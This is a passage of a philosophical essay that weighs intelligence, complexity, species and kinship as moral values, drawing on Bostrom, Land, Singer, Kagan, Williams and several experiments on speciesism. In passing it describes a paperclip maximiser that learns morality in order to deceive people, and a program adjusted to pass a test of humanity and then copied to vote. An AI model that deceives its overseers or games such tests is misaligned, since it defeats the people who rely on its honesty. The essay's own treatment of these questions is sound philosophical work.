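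The essay also cites human history as evidence. Our ancestors' urge to see what was in the next valley eventually led their descendants to map the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and an appetite for status led to category theory and rockets. This suggests that goals broaden as minds improve, but they seem to broaden in many directions. People with the time and money to do as they like garden, play football, cook and spend time with their grandchildren, and only some take up physics.

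How much growth an agent gives up to guard its goal in step 2 also matters. A paperclip maximiser that understands its situation will build up its intelligence as its rival does, and put off making paperclips. Suppose guarding its goal takes up 1% of its growth, so its resources double 0.99 times a year while the rival's double once. The rival will be only 7% larger after ten years, but about a thousand times larger after a thousand years. So even a small loss of growth can decide a very long contest, but it hardly matters if one agent wins early and shuts the others down.

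The essay calls this possibility "the real crux" and answers that the winner could not stop thinking, because it would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. That seems right, but it only shows that the winner would have to stay intelligent, not that its goal would change. A machine that spent a billion years working out how to protect its paperclip factories would still be doing it for the paperclips.

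One reader doubted that competition favours intelligence. The reader argued that ants have been very successful by fitting their surroundings closely, and that small programs might beat much larger minds by being fast, numerous and varied, since they could reproduce with very few resources and copy useful tricks from their competitors. The essayist replied that ants are not competing with humans to rule the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is a good answer about ants, which evolve slowly, but the reader was worried about programs that would adapt much faster.

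### From what survives to what is good

The essay says that the winning minds may be cold and indifferent to whether people survive, and its writer agrees in the comments that peaceful coexistence is unlikely. But it argues that a future without humans need not be worthless, because if value means "richer cognition, agency, understanding, beauty, and evaluative structure", human brains are probably not the only things that can create it. In later comments the writer goes further, arguing that a universe organised around paperclips would be worthless because paperclips are dead residue, whereas growing intelligence is the only process we know of that can create new value.

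None of this follows from the argument about selection. *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives inside crabs, is descended from animals with limbs and a gut. The adult female has neither and consists largely of a network of threads running through its host. Selection favoured this change, but nobody thinks that makes the barnacle an improvement. If selection instead favours great minds, that can't be what makes them good either. People who admire the minds in the essay's future must have a reason that would still hold if selection favoured organisms like *Sacculina* instead.

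The essay does suggest such a reason, but its list includes beauty, which a very capable mind might have no interest in making. The claim about creating new value has a similar gap, because intelligence has also given people better instruments of torture. Another participant, who broadly shares Land's outlook, was asked to imagine a being they would value less as it grew more intelligent, and thought of an AI that tortures. The participant was only describing a preference, but someone who valued only intelligence would have to want the torturer to be as intelligent as possible.

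A critic in the same discussion wanted a distant future in which nobody tortures or kills beings that can feel, and in which many minds go on growing freely and seek each other out for love, play and conversation. The critic thought competition alone would bring about neither. They also asked why a value should be considered better because many different minds would converge on it. The reply was that "intelligence is good" matches the Land sympathiser's feelings better than "human intelligence is good", and that the critic couldn't give an ultimate justification for their own values either. This reply makes intelligence a terminal value that some people have, and gives people who don't share that value no reason to adopt it.

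### What would maximise problem-solving?

To apply the test by a better strategy, we need some idea of what maximum intelligence would look like. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that makes this fairly concrete. They scored an agent by how well it achieves goals in every environment a computer could simulate, then added up the results, giving simpler environments more weight. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything, or on which problems are worth solving.

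An agent that wanted the highest possible score on problem-solving would need a great deal of computing power, and therefore energy. The obvious nearby source is the Sun, so the agent would probably take apart the planets for material and surround the Sun with computers to use all its light. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of that light, so the agent would lose very little by sparing it. But if the agent values only problem-solving, it has no reason to accept even that small loss, and it would take apart the Earth too.

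Nobody knows what kinds of computing, if any, produce experience, so it is hard to say whether a machine that maximised intelligence would have it. Experience might come with every sufficiently powerful mind. If it didn't, the machine would have no reason to add it. Play is easier to judge, because young animals seem to play partly for practice, and a machine could get the same practice from simulations without enjoying them.

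It is less clear whether maximizing intelligence would preserve friendship. Light takes over sixteen minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so a computer of that size could not think as a single quick mind. It would be more like a society whose members have to cooperate. Affection and loyalty help humans cooperate, partly because people can't inspect each other's intentions. Copies of one program that could read each other's code might need only a protocol for sharing results.

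In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how competition could lead to something similar without anyone aiming at it. He imagines an economy of digital minds that can be copied and altered at will. At first they resemble human minds. Then firms find it cheaper to hand over separate mental tasks to specialised modules, as a company today might hire an outside accountant, and minds that still do these tasks themselves fall behind. Leisure, humour and anything else that isn't profitable may disappear in the same way. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only modules trading with each other. The result, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children", could be richer and more intricate than anything on Earth and contain nobody whose welfare matters.

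He presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast. It is still awkward for the selection argument, because in his story competition produces more and more problem-solving while removing the minds that might have enjoyed it. Faggella would reject this society because it isn't conscious. Many people who say they want a more intelligent universe would presumably reject it too, which means they had assumed intelligence would bring experience with it. Land could accept the result, in which case intelligence is not a fake utility function for him, though most people will find his future bleak.

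### Complexity and Chaitin's constant

People who are drawn to intelligence as a value are often drawn to complexity too. *Complexity based moral values*, another LessWrong post, argues that ordinary moral judgements already follow complexity. Most people value the pleasure of looking at a painting, which involves a huge amount of neural machinery. Many of them are repelled by pleasure produced with a wire, a resistor and a battery, and the post attributes this to its simplicity. Valuing complexity also fits intuitions about copies rather well. If someone duplicated your brain and synchronised the two copies every twenty seconds, it would seem odd to say that you now deserved twice the candy. Two nearly identical brains take hardly any longer to describe than one, so complexity barely increases, whereas total happiness doubles. Torture is a harder case for this view, because it implies that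 torturing both copies would be hardly worse than torturing one.

A reader objected that people want each other to be happy for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple. They are glad if you enjoy a work of art, but not if you are happy because the numbers of red and black cars you saw on the way to work had a prime greatest common divisor. The post's writer replied that this calculation is far simpler than recognising a picture. Another participant therefore offered the writer a hypothetical pill that would make happiness depend on a function much more complicated than the present one and completely unrelated to it. The writer never said they would take it. A third reader argued that making a life more complicated doesn't make it good, just as making beliefs consistent doesn't make them true, even though true beliefs are consistent.

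Maximizing complexity literally would produce disorder, like the static in the first section. When one reader said that pursuing complexity at face value would mean pursuing entropy, or disorder, the post's writer agreed and said the way to do it would be to heat a person to the highest attainable temperature or throw them into a black hole. The writer could agree without giving up their view because they had offered complexity as a description of human judgement, not as a goal for a machine.

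In the comments on MacAskill's 2012 post, a reader suggested maximising complexity by filling the universe with the digits of Chaitin's constant, but thought this would be "very boring and stupid". The constant, also called omega, is the probability that a computer program whose bits come from coin tosses will eventually stop. In a suitable programming language, each program of *n* bits that stops adds 2^−n to omega. Omega has an exact value, but its discoverer, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, writes in the journal Inference that its bits have their values "for no reason simpler than themselves".

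Omega is a better example than static because it is full of information. Someone who knew its first *n* bits could find out whether any program of up to *n* bits ever stops. They would run every program side by side, adding 2^−n for each *n*-bit program that stopped, until the total agreed with the bits they knew. Any program of that length still running would then run for ever, because if it stopped it would push the total above omega. This would settle a great many mathematical questions. For example, a short program can look for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop only if it finds one. So a defender of complexity who says that they meant meaningful complexity, and not noise, has not yet ruled out a universe full of omega. (No computer could work out more than a limited number of its digits, so the plan would fail, but that is hardly why people dislike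 it.)

Part of the trouble is that "complexity" means something different in mathematics than in everyday speech. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* contrasts the mathematical meaning with what most people picture, a vast and impressive collection of wheels and gears. Suppose a computer with unlimited memory simulated the whole universe from the laws of physics. The program could be quite short, so the entire history of the universe, including every living thing and work of art, would have very low Kolmogorov complexity.

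The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called *logical depth*, which fits the everyday idea better. It is roughly how long it takes to compute an object from its shortest description. Static is shallow because its shortest program just prints it out, and a crystal is shallow too. A living body is deep because it took billions of years of evolution to produce. But anyone who maximised depth would want the results of the longest calculations they could carry out, and the best way to get those would again be to surround the Sun with computers.

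### Would intelligence discover what is worth wanting?

Defenders of intelligence have a better reply than accepting a star wrapped in computers, which is that such a powerful mind would not go on solving arbitrary problems because it would also work out what is worth wanting. If friendship and play are worth having, it would discover this and make room for them, and otherwise humans are wrong to value them.

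Land makes a similar point in his essay *Will-to-Think*. Yudkowsky had argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, since he doesn't want people to die. Land imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land says that refusing this pill means trusting something above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and he thinks nobody can consistently do so. But whether Gandhi has a reason to take the pill depends on why his values would change. He has one if he would give up non-violence because he had understood something new, but not if the pill would simply damage his sympathy for others as a side effect. Land's description leaves both possibilities open.

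The reply assumes that some facts about what is worth wanting don't depend on what anyone happens to want, which is roughly what philosophers call *moral realism*. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. J. L. Mackie, the best-known opponent, argued in 1977 that no such facts exist, because they would be unlike anything else in the universe. If he was right, a greater intelligence would have no such facts to discover.

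A moral realist may also doubt that intelligence is enough to find moral facts. Careful reasoning makes beliefs more coherent, but there may be many fully coherent moral outlooks and no way for a reasoner to tell which one is true. An optimist can answer that intelligent minds discover mathematical truths, which, like moral facts, aren't physical objects.

Both sides use an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much it will hurt when Tuesday arrives. Parfit thinks this is irrational, and an optimist can add that a sufficiently intelligent man would see that and change his preference. Bostrom can agree that the man is irrational and still keep the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence"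 he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and the man could be superb at all three.

Even a mind that found the moral facts might not act on them. David Hume thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and many philosophers still agree with him. Despite its opposition to paperclip maximisers, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* likewise accepts that a mind could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, and that no argument compels every possible mind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful. He points out that in the usual story, the paperclip maximiser masters moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. He says this is possible but not obvious.

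Bostrom's thesis is only that a brilliant mind with a worthless goal could exist. Someone who shares Aaronson's hope can accept that and still bet that people will rarely build one. The stakes of that bet would be very high, and there is little evidence to base it on.

It also fits badly with the argument from selection. Suppose a powerful mind discovers that friendship matters more than growth, and slows its growth for the sake of its friends. In a long contest it will lose to a mind that made no such discovery, just as the paperclip maximiser was supposed to lose. The two arguments agree only if growth in intelligence matters most, which is the conclusion they were meant to support.

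Someone who gives this reply no longer treats intelligence as the goal. They want an enormously powerful mind because they expect it to find out what is worth wanting. If a less intelligent mind found the answer first, they would presumably follow that answer, and if great intelligence reliably led minds away from it, they would want less intelligence. They value intelligence as a means, just as the brother in Yudkowsky's example wanted penicillin only because it would probably save his sister.

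## Species membership

People who measure moral weight by intelligence often struggle to account for infants and people with dementia, and many fall back on species. They say an infant matters more than a pig because it is human. This could mean that being human matters in itself, so a creature with the same mind but different ancestors would count for less. Or "human" could be a proxy for something that nearly all humans have and hardly any other animals do, such as the ability to reason, in which case species matters only as evidence of that trait.

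Almost nobody proposes being human as something to maximise. An agent that maximised the number of living humans could keep most of them unconscious on drips, since they would still be human. People use species to decide who counts and how much, so the way to test this criterion is to change only the species and see whether the judgement changes.

### Singer on equal interests

Singer (1974), in *All Animals Are Equal*, discusses *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, a 1790s satire in which the philosopher Thomas Taylor tried to show that Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women would give rights to dogs and horses too. Singer agrees with the obvious reply, that women can vote as sensibly as men while dogs can't vote at all, but thinks it doesn't go far enough. Humans also differ from each other in strength, intelligence, kindness and sensitivity to pain, so they would not be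 equal if equality depended on being alike. He takes equality to be a rule about how to treat others, and his rule is the unitarian one that Kagan rejects. It doesn't require treating a pig the same as a human, since a pig has no use for a vote, but if the pig's pain is like a human's, it counts just as much.

Singer draws the boundary of moral concern at sentience. A stone has no interest in not being kicked along the road, because it cannot suffer, but a mouse does. He asks researchers who experiment on animals whether they would do the same experiment on an orphaned human infant no more aware than the animal. If they would not, he says, they are biased towards their own species.

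Kagan had long found Singer's charge against speciesism compelling, but he came to doubt it in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016). Kagan's main objection, as Hopster describes it in *The Speciesism Debate* (2019), is that a speciesist can hold that it matters whose pain it is. Singer relies on an intuition that the line between feeling and not feeling is morally important, so a speciesist may rely on an intuition that the line between humans and animals is important too. Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan has misconstrued both his argument and his principle. Hopster defends Singer on other grounds, arguing that equal consideration draws on fairness, which most people already value, while the speciesist's principle draws on favouritism, and that men could write a similar principle favouring men.

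Singer's boundary rests on more than an intuition, since his example of the stone explains why a being that feels nothing has no interests to weigh. But the example doesn't explain why similar interests must weigh the same, which is the step Kagan questions.

Singer's rule may also settle fewer cases than it seems to. Hopster compares humans with green sea turtles, which live alone and don't look after their young. A human parent may suffer terribly when a child dies, and the turtle probably has no comparable interest. Someone can therefore put grieving parents first without favouring them because of their species.

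### Williams on taking sides

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouritism towards humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that when people hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, they need no further reason to help. He thought that ethics is something humans do, using concepts that human life has shaped, including loyalty to one's own kind. He did not claim that humans matter more to the universe. He imagined an invasion by intelligent but disgusting aliens who mean to exterminate us. People would call on each other to "stand up for human beings", and Williams says this would be an ethical appeal of a kind we already understand, much like an appeal to defend one's culture.

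Hopster answers that having a concept of loyalty to one's group doesn't show that anyone should act on it. The invasion is also a poor test of loyalty, because under Singer's rule it is already wrong to kill eight billion people who want to live, unless the aliens have even more at stake. A pig in the same position would be just as entitled to resist. To test loyalty, Williams needed a case in which both sides have the same amount to lose.

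Hopster suggests a better defence. Humans have built up knowledge, art, hospitals and schools over many generations, which may make our species especially worth preserving and most human lives richer than other animals'. That seems plausible, but it makes species a stand-in for culture. If the aliens had better hospitals and a longer history of art, the same argument would favour them.

### Superman and the Atlans

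Kagan doubts that most people care about species membership. He points out that Superman isn't human, yet hardly anyone thinks his agony matters less for that reason. Nobody watching the film *E.T.* is comforted that the dying creature isn't *Homo sapiens*. Kagan concludes that people are *personists*, who value being a person, meaning rational and self-aware. Some humans are not persons in this sense, so he extends the view to those who could have been persons, using the idea of modal status described earlier. He is not confident that anyone can adequately defend this view, but he thinks it describes most people better than speciesism does.

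Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, ran six studies with 2,217 participants to test whether people favour humans for their minds or for their species. In one study, participants imagined that a human and an Atlan, a member of an alien species with mental abilities like ours, were about to die and that they could save only one. About a third said they would toss a coin, and over half said they would save the human. When the choice was between a human and a member of a newly discovered ape species, also with similar abilities, 85% said they would save the human. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, points out that personists should have tossed a coin in both cases.

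This is good evidence against Kagan's description, though somewhat weaker than Jaquet suggests. A woman who rescues her own daughter from a fire before someone else's need not think her daughter's life is worth more. Participants who saved the human may have been taking sides in the same way. Caviola and colleagues found that many participants thought every individual should put its own species first, which is close to Williams's position and implies that an Atlan should save the Atlan. Some participants also tended to see humans as worth more in an absolute sense, which would give even an Atlan a reason to save the human.

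The ape did worse than the alien, so participants were not just sorting creatures into humans and non-humans. Favouring kin doesn't explain the difference either, because apes are our relatives and Atlans are not. Perhaps participants didn't quite believe in such a clever ape, or perhaps "ape" made them think of zoos and "alien" of E.T.

Mental capacity made some difference, but participants thought it mattered more for animals than for humans. If "human" were only a proxy for a certain kind of mind, there would be no reason for mental capacity to matter more in one group than in the other. In earlier studies, reported in *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) similarly found that people value members of some species less even after accounting for how intelligent and sentient they believe them to be.

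### Children's choices

Adults may have learned to think like this. In two studies reported in *Children Prioritize Humans over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 people, both adults and children aged five to nine, to choose between saving some number of humans and some number of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as highly as a human's. They cared less about pigs, but most still chose ten pigs over one human.

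The adults' preference is common around the world. Wilks and colleagues cite a very large study of what self-driving cars should do in a crash, in which saving humans before animals was one of the two strongest preferences. (The other was to save as many lives as possible.)

The children may have cared less about species, or they may have thought less about how much a human's mind differs from a dog's. To separate these explanations, *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) gave children and adults in the United States and Spain choices that varied both the species, human or monkey, and the individual's cognitive capacity. As the title suggests, people seem to start caring about species itself as they grow up. This makes it less likely that humans are born with a fixed preference for their own species. It doesn't show that the adults are wrong, since children also have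 to learn why breaking a promise is bad.

### Is species a shortcut?

People who are asked why humans matter more than other animals usually mention reason or self-awareness, not species. The philosopher Stijn Bruers infers that they use species as a shortcut for detecting higher mental abilities, much as an airline worried about eyesight might retire all its pilots at a certain age.

Jaquet tests the idea that people use species as a proxy for personhood by imagining glasses that make persons glow. The glasses sometimes make mistakes, but fewer than someone who judges by species. An airline that cared only about eyesight would replace its age limit with a more accurate test. Similarly, if people cared only about personhood, they would buy the glasses and start treating humans who don't glow as badly as they now treat pigs. Jaquet doesn't believe they would. He thinks people favour humans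 first, then look for a respectable reason and come up with mental ability.

Bruers's side could answer that using species as a shortcut for personhood has become a habit, just as someone who learned in childhood to fear snakes may still fear harmless ones. Jaquet replies that the ability to use language was always a better sign of personhood than species, so it would be odd for almost everyone to have settled on species. And a person whose habit now responds to species is a speciesist, however the habit began.

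The philosopher Travis Timmerman argues that hardly anyone really believes that all humans have a higher status than all other animals. He imagines a baby called Anomaly, born to human parents with a mutation so large that she could never have children with a human. She looks like any other baby, but her mind will never develop beyond a dog's. He also imagines Irene, a woman with a similar mental disability whose body a mad scientist has altered to look exactly like a dog's. Anomaly isn't human if DNA defines a species, and Irene isn't if appearance and behaviour define it. Timmerman expects people who call themselves speciesists to insist that both matter fully and to give up their principle when they see what it implies, and he concludes that they never believed it.

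Jaquet thinks they would more likely say that Anomaly and Irene are obviously human, and that the biologists' definitions are no good for ethics. He also argues that people who give up a principle on seeing what follows from it must have believed it before, since otherwise they could not have changed their minds. This is a useful correction to the term "fake utility function", because a person can sincerely believe a one-line account of their values and still be wrong about what they value.

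### Jaquet's debunking argument

Suppose people do value species for itself. In earlier work, Jaquet argued that they should distrust this belief because of where it comes from. Hopster describes the general form of such arguments:

1. Some process explains why we have a moral intuition.
2. That process does not tend to produce true moral beliefs.
3. So having the intuition doesn't justify the belief.

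Disgust is a standard example. It evolved to keep people away from bad food and parasites, so feeling disgusted by someone's behaviour is poor evidence that it is wrong. Jaquet has in mind the process of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they believe. Most people like animals and also eat them, and believing that animals matter much less than humans can ease that discomfort.

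Hopster has two objections. First, Jaquet counted as a speciesist anyone who sees some morally important difference between humans and other animals. Singer sees one too, since he thinks a human often loses more by dying, so debunking that belief doesn't bear directly on his disagreement with the speciesists. Second, eating meat is probably one reason people discount animals, but nobody has shown that it is the main one.

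The experiments support Hopster's second objection. Few of the adults who chose one human over 100 dogs can have eaten dogs regularly, and nobody has eaten an Atlan. Jaquet could reply that a belief people formed about farm animals has spread to everything that isn't human. In his 2025 paper, he also mentions an explanation popular among psychologists, that people tend to discriminate against outsiders and see animals as outsiders. This fits the Atlan case much better, and it may serve his argument just as well because it is also an unflattering origin for the belief.

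Even a successful debunking would show only that the intuition is not evidence. Species might still matter for some other reason, but speciesists would then need an argument like Williams's and couldn't just appeal to the strength of their feeling.

### The line of ancestors

Gloor's *Arguments Against Speciesism* contains a thought experiment about the boundary of the human species. A line of females starts with a woman alive today and runs back through her mother and grandmother to the last common ancestor of humans and cows, then forward from mother to daughter to a living cow. The common ancestor was probably a small furry animal that lived around 90 million years ago, so the line contains tens of millions of individuals. Any two neighbours are mother and daughter, and they resemble each other about as closely as mothers and daughters do now. If every human has a special status that no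 other animal has, then somewhere in the line a daughter has this status and her mother lacks it, which seems absurd.

One reader called this argument a common fallacy. The temperature of water also varies continuously, and no particular fraction of a degree turns cold water into hot, but hot and cold water are still different. The reader is right that many tiny steps can add up to a difference that matters, so the line of ancestors can't prove that there is no important difference between a woman and a cow.

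But another reader observed that the pleasure of a shower also changes gradually as the water warms. If species works like temperature, moral weight should fall a little with each generation back along the line, and no mother should count for much less than her daughter. A speciesist could accept this and weight every animal by how closely it is related to living humans. They would then have to choose how steeply the weight falls, since biology doesn't determine it. They would also have to rank a chimpanzee above any alien, however wise, because aliens are not related to us.

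Singer's boundary, the capacity to feel, faces the same difficulty. If we follow our ancestors back far enough, we reach creatures with no nervous system. Either feeling began in a daughter whose mother felt nothing, or it developed gradually. So the line of ancestors is no more an objection to valuing species than to valuing the capacity to feel. It does show that nature has no sharp boundary to match a sharp difference in moral status. The boundary around humans looks sharp today because the animals in between are extinct. If a few thousand *Homo erectus* were still alive, people would have to decide whether to treat them as humans, for example by sending them to school instead of keeping them in a zoo.

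### Species as a working rule

A law can draw a sharp line even where nature has none, as voting ages do. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, agreed with Gloor that species is irrelevant in itself, but called it "an extremely powerful summary piece of information" about a creature's abilities, psychology and relationships with others. Someone who knows only that a stranger is human can guess that they talk, can keep a promise, will work today for money next month, and have relatives who would miss them. A paramedic therefore doesn't need to check for any of this before treating someone who is unconscious.

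Another reader of Gloor's essay pointed out that simple rules are less vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Suppose the law protected only people who passed a test of self-awareness. Those who stood to gain from someone's death, such as heirs or an insurer paying for expensive care, would want that person to fail, and whoever set the test could make it harder. Officials in the American South did much the same with literacy tests for voters. A species rule needs no examiner, anyone can see whether the authorities are following it, and a person who has a stroke is still protected.

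In *The argument from marginal cases*, Jeff Kaufman defends the rule on similar grounds. He would kill any number of chickens to save one person, leaving aside how much other people would miss the chickens. He suspects that a few humans lack whatever makes the rest of us matter, but he isn't sure where the line falls and thinks that drawing one among humans would do enormous harm to society. He therefore treats all humans as equals, which he sees as the most obvious line for people to agree on.

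People can still get around a simple rule by arguing about what its terms mean. A reader reminded Kaufman that those who wanted to mistreat a group have often said its members weren't really human, and that people now have similar arguments about fetuses and brain-dead patients. Genetics has made the claims about groups much harder to defend, but it doesn't help with the newer arguments, because fetuses and brain-dead patients have human DNA.

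These are strong reasons to protect every human, but not to leave animals out. In 1999 Britain banned narrow stalls for pregnant pigs, and no infant or patient became less safe as a result. Someone can therefore accept everything Kaufman says about the dangers of grading humans and still agree with Singer about pigs.

### Creatures the rule was not made for

A creature's species tells us a lot about it because the creatures we meet fall into clearly separated kinds, but technology could change that. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan imagines inserting genes into a dog so that its brain slowly grows new tissue and it becomes noticeably more intelligent every month. After several years the dog is a person, by the same gradual process that turns an infant into one. A rule that protected only humans would give the dog no more protection than it had as a puppy, even though it could now read the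 rule and object to it.

The dog is also awkward for Kagan. If the potential to become a person gives a being a higher status, all dogs might gain that status once the treatment became available, even those that never received it. Jaquet makes the same point about fish, and thinks it obvious that people would care about fish just as much as they do now. Kagan can avoid this by counting only beings that could once have become persons and no longer can. But this would give the higher status to an infant born without most of its brain and not to a healthy newborn, and McMahan sees no reason why lost potential should matter more than potential a being still has.

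Gloor once thought that enhancing people would eventually produce a new species that would treat the remaining humans badly, and he considered this a decisive argument against enhancement. He later decided that a new species would be harmless in itself and that the danger was in how its members might think. If they believed, like many of Caviola's participants, that everyone should put their own species first, they could treat ordinary humans much as we treat chickens, and humans who had lived by the same rule could hardly object on principle.

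The species rule would work worst of all for digital minds. Suppose engineers scan a dying woman's brain and run an exact simulation of it on a computer, and the simulation has experiences. It would have her memories, sense of humour and plans for the summer, but no DNA and so no species. Under the rule, the simulation would not count at all, even though the woman counted fully before the scan.

A test of mental abilities would include her, but digital minds would make such a test much easier to game. One reader of Kaufman's post imagined a law that gave human rights to any program that could convince people it was human 70% of the time, and asked what would happen to a program that managed 69.9%. The program's owner would presumably adjust it until it passed, whether or not it felt anything, and then make a million copies that could vote in the next election.

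## Family, race and other groups

People also favour groups much smaller than their species, such as their family, nation or race. This doesn't require believing that the group's members matter more than anyone else. A mother who puts her daughter first usually expects the neighbours to put their own children first. Someone who favours a race often makes a stronger claim, that its members are better, and that claim can be false. Other people judge each person by what that person's group is like on average, without favouring any group.

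### Saving one's own child

The LessWrong readers who disagreed in 2012 about how much animals matter also disagreed about children. One wrote that they cared more about their own child's suffering than about that of another reader's child, and expected the other reader to feel the reverse. The same reader proposed giving an average human a weight of 1, close relatives and friends more, and animals less. Another participant called this "kind of evil", because such a parent would save their own child even if another child had a better chance of surviving.

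Whether a parent saves their own child or a stranger's depends on how much more they value their own child and on each child's odds. Suppose a parent gives their own child a weight of 3 and a stranger's child a weight of 1. A 20% chance of saving their own child is then worth 0.6, and a 90% chance of saving the stranger's is worth 0.9, so the parent saves the stranger's child. If their own child's chance rises to 40%, it is worth 1.2, and the parent saves their own. The critic was right that a parent who favors their own child will sometimes leave the child with better odds to die, but not always.

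The critic thought that all humans share the same basic values, and that evolution has biased parents towards their own offspring. An opponent replied that favouring one's own children is a preference, like a liking for yoghurt ice cream, and not a bias. A bias distorts how people process information, while a preference is what they act on afterwards. The opponent also doubted that even one person in a million would value a random stranger's life as highly as a close relative's or friend's. If there are standard human values, the opponent argued, favouring relatives and friends must be one of them.

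The opponent seems to be right about the word "bias". Parents can be biased in the ordinary sense, as when they overrate their child's singing. A father might save his son because he overestimates the boy's chances, and accurate odds would change his mind. If he knows the odds and saves his son anyway, he has made no mistake about the facts. But a preference can be wrong even if nearly everyone shares it, so calling it a value doesn't settle whether he should act on it.

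### Special obligations

Philosophers ask whether parents owe their own children more than they owe others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* distinguishes two ways they might. A *derivative* obligation serves a more general aim. For example, if parents should look after their own children only because this is the best way to get all children looked after, the obligation lapses whenever a parent can do more good elsewhere. A *genuine* special obligation still gives the parent a reason to look after their own child in that case, though other reasons may outweigh it.

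*The Special Obligations Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) defends the derivative kind. Young children need devoted adults, and parents can meet this need better than a public that meddles equally in every child's upbringing. An attractive feature of this view is that orphans and abused children remain everyone's responsibility. But if a parent can save either their own child or five others, under utilitarianism they should save the five, though a loving parent will probably save their own child. Parfit called this *blameless wrongdoing*, because the act is wrong but comes from motives that are good to have.

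Bernard Williams objected to justifying love by general principles. *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976) discusses a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks both that she is his wife and that morality permits people to save their wives in such situations, Williams says he has "one thought too many", since she might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

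The philosopher Peter Railton has argued that people who want to do the most good should often learn to love others without stopping to calculate. On this view, the man can save his wife without the extra thought, and the general principle only explains why it is good that such husbands exist. This answers Williams's complaint about motive fairly well. But the view still implies that the man does wrong whenever saving a stranger would have been slightly better, and most people don't think marriage or friendship regularly leads them to do wrong.

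Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, defends genuine special obligations with a short argument:

1. We have good reason to value some of our relationships for their own sake.
2. Part of valuing a relationship in this way is seeing it as a source of special obligations.
3. So we have good reason to see ourselves as having special obligations.

The second step is plausible, since a man who never saw a friend's illness as a reason to visit would hardly value the friendship. The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because people can have good reason to see themselves inaccurately. An athlete, for example, may run faster if she overestimates her chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty, using the example of a reading group whose founders declare everyone on the west side of town a member. A resident might have good reason to value her membership, but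 she does nothing wrong by staying at home. Scheffler therefore needs to explain which connections between people count as relationships.

*The ethics of partiality* (Lange 2022) compares this view with two others. Williams based partiality on the projects that give a person's life meaning. But a drummer can give up drumming without wronging anyone, whereas a father can't give up his son so freely. Simon Keller bases partiality on the value of the individual child. This fits how parents think, because a mother comforting her daughter is usually thinking about the girl, not their relationship. But his view makes it harder to explain why a stranger's equally valuable child has a weaker claim on her.

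Partiality can also be unfair to people outside the relationship. Lange describes a society of three people in which two become close. The two now have each other's company and help, while the third person has neither and loses out whenever one of them can help only one person. Defenders of partiality answer that the pair owe each other more without owing the third person any less. This answer works when there is enough help for everyone, but not when a lone rescuer at a fire can save only one person.

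Parents who favor their own children can even leave them worse off. In one of Parfit's cases, two parents who cannot communicate each choose between giving their own child a small benefit (say, worth 1) and enabling the other parent to give theirs a larger one (worth 3). Whatever the other does, each parent helps their own child more by choosing the smaller benefit, but if both do this, each child gets 1 instead of 3. One LessWrong reader saw that the rescue case could have the same structure. Real parents cooperate indirectly when they pay for a fire brigade that rescues whichever child it can reach, since this makes every child safer, though the reader doubted that any would cooperate.

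Hardly any parent values only their own child. Chappell and Meissner point out that a parent who did would let a billion other children die to save theirs. Most parents give their own child extra weight, but not unlimited weight. Chappell and Meissner object that any limit is arbitrary, and ask why a parent should save the other children instead at one number and not at a slightly higher one. This objection seems weak, because nobody knows exactly how many headaches are as bad as a broken leg either, and utilitarians still think both matter.

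### Why a race is not like a family

If people may favour their families, it might seem that they may also favour their race. Some philosophers see the two as more alike than most people would like. Paul Gomberg has argued that partiality to fellow citizens is no more justified than racism. Chappell and Meissner warn that some forms of partiality people accept today may later look indefensible, as some once-accepted forms do now.

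Family probably differs from race in that it involves relationships. Two white strangers on a train have no more history with each other than either has with the Black passenger opposite. *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love* (2023) argues that only loving relationships can ground special duties, in which case a shared race grounds none. Shared citizenship would rarely meet that standard either, so people who want to keep special duties to compatriots would need a broader account.

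A broader account can imply duties within too many groups. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that members of a group owe each other something if they accept special responsibilities to one another and show equal concern for every member. A white supremacist organisation could meet these conditions, and its members would then have duties to each other. It is hard to see why a shared commitment to mistreating people should create any duties at all, even ones that the members' duties to everyone else always outweigh. Scheffler can avoid this result because his argument covers only relationships that people have good reason to value.

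### When racists learn the facts

Besides appealing to loyalty, most racists have said that other races are stupid, dangerous or unable to feel as they do. The LessWrong critic of partial parents found hope in this, arguing that racists change their minds when they see evidence that members of other races are people like themselves, so race was never what they valued. On this view, a Nazi who kills Jews because he thinks they are destroying civilisation wants to protect civilisation, as his opponents do, but is mistaken about how.

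The critic treats hostility to a race as a means to an end, like the penicillin in the first section. If a woman opposes immigration from some country only because she thinks its people commit more crime, and stops opposing it when she sees accurate figures, she wasn't opposed to those people as such.

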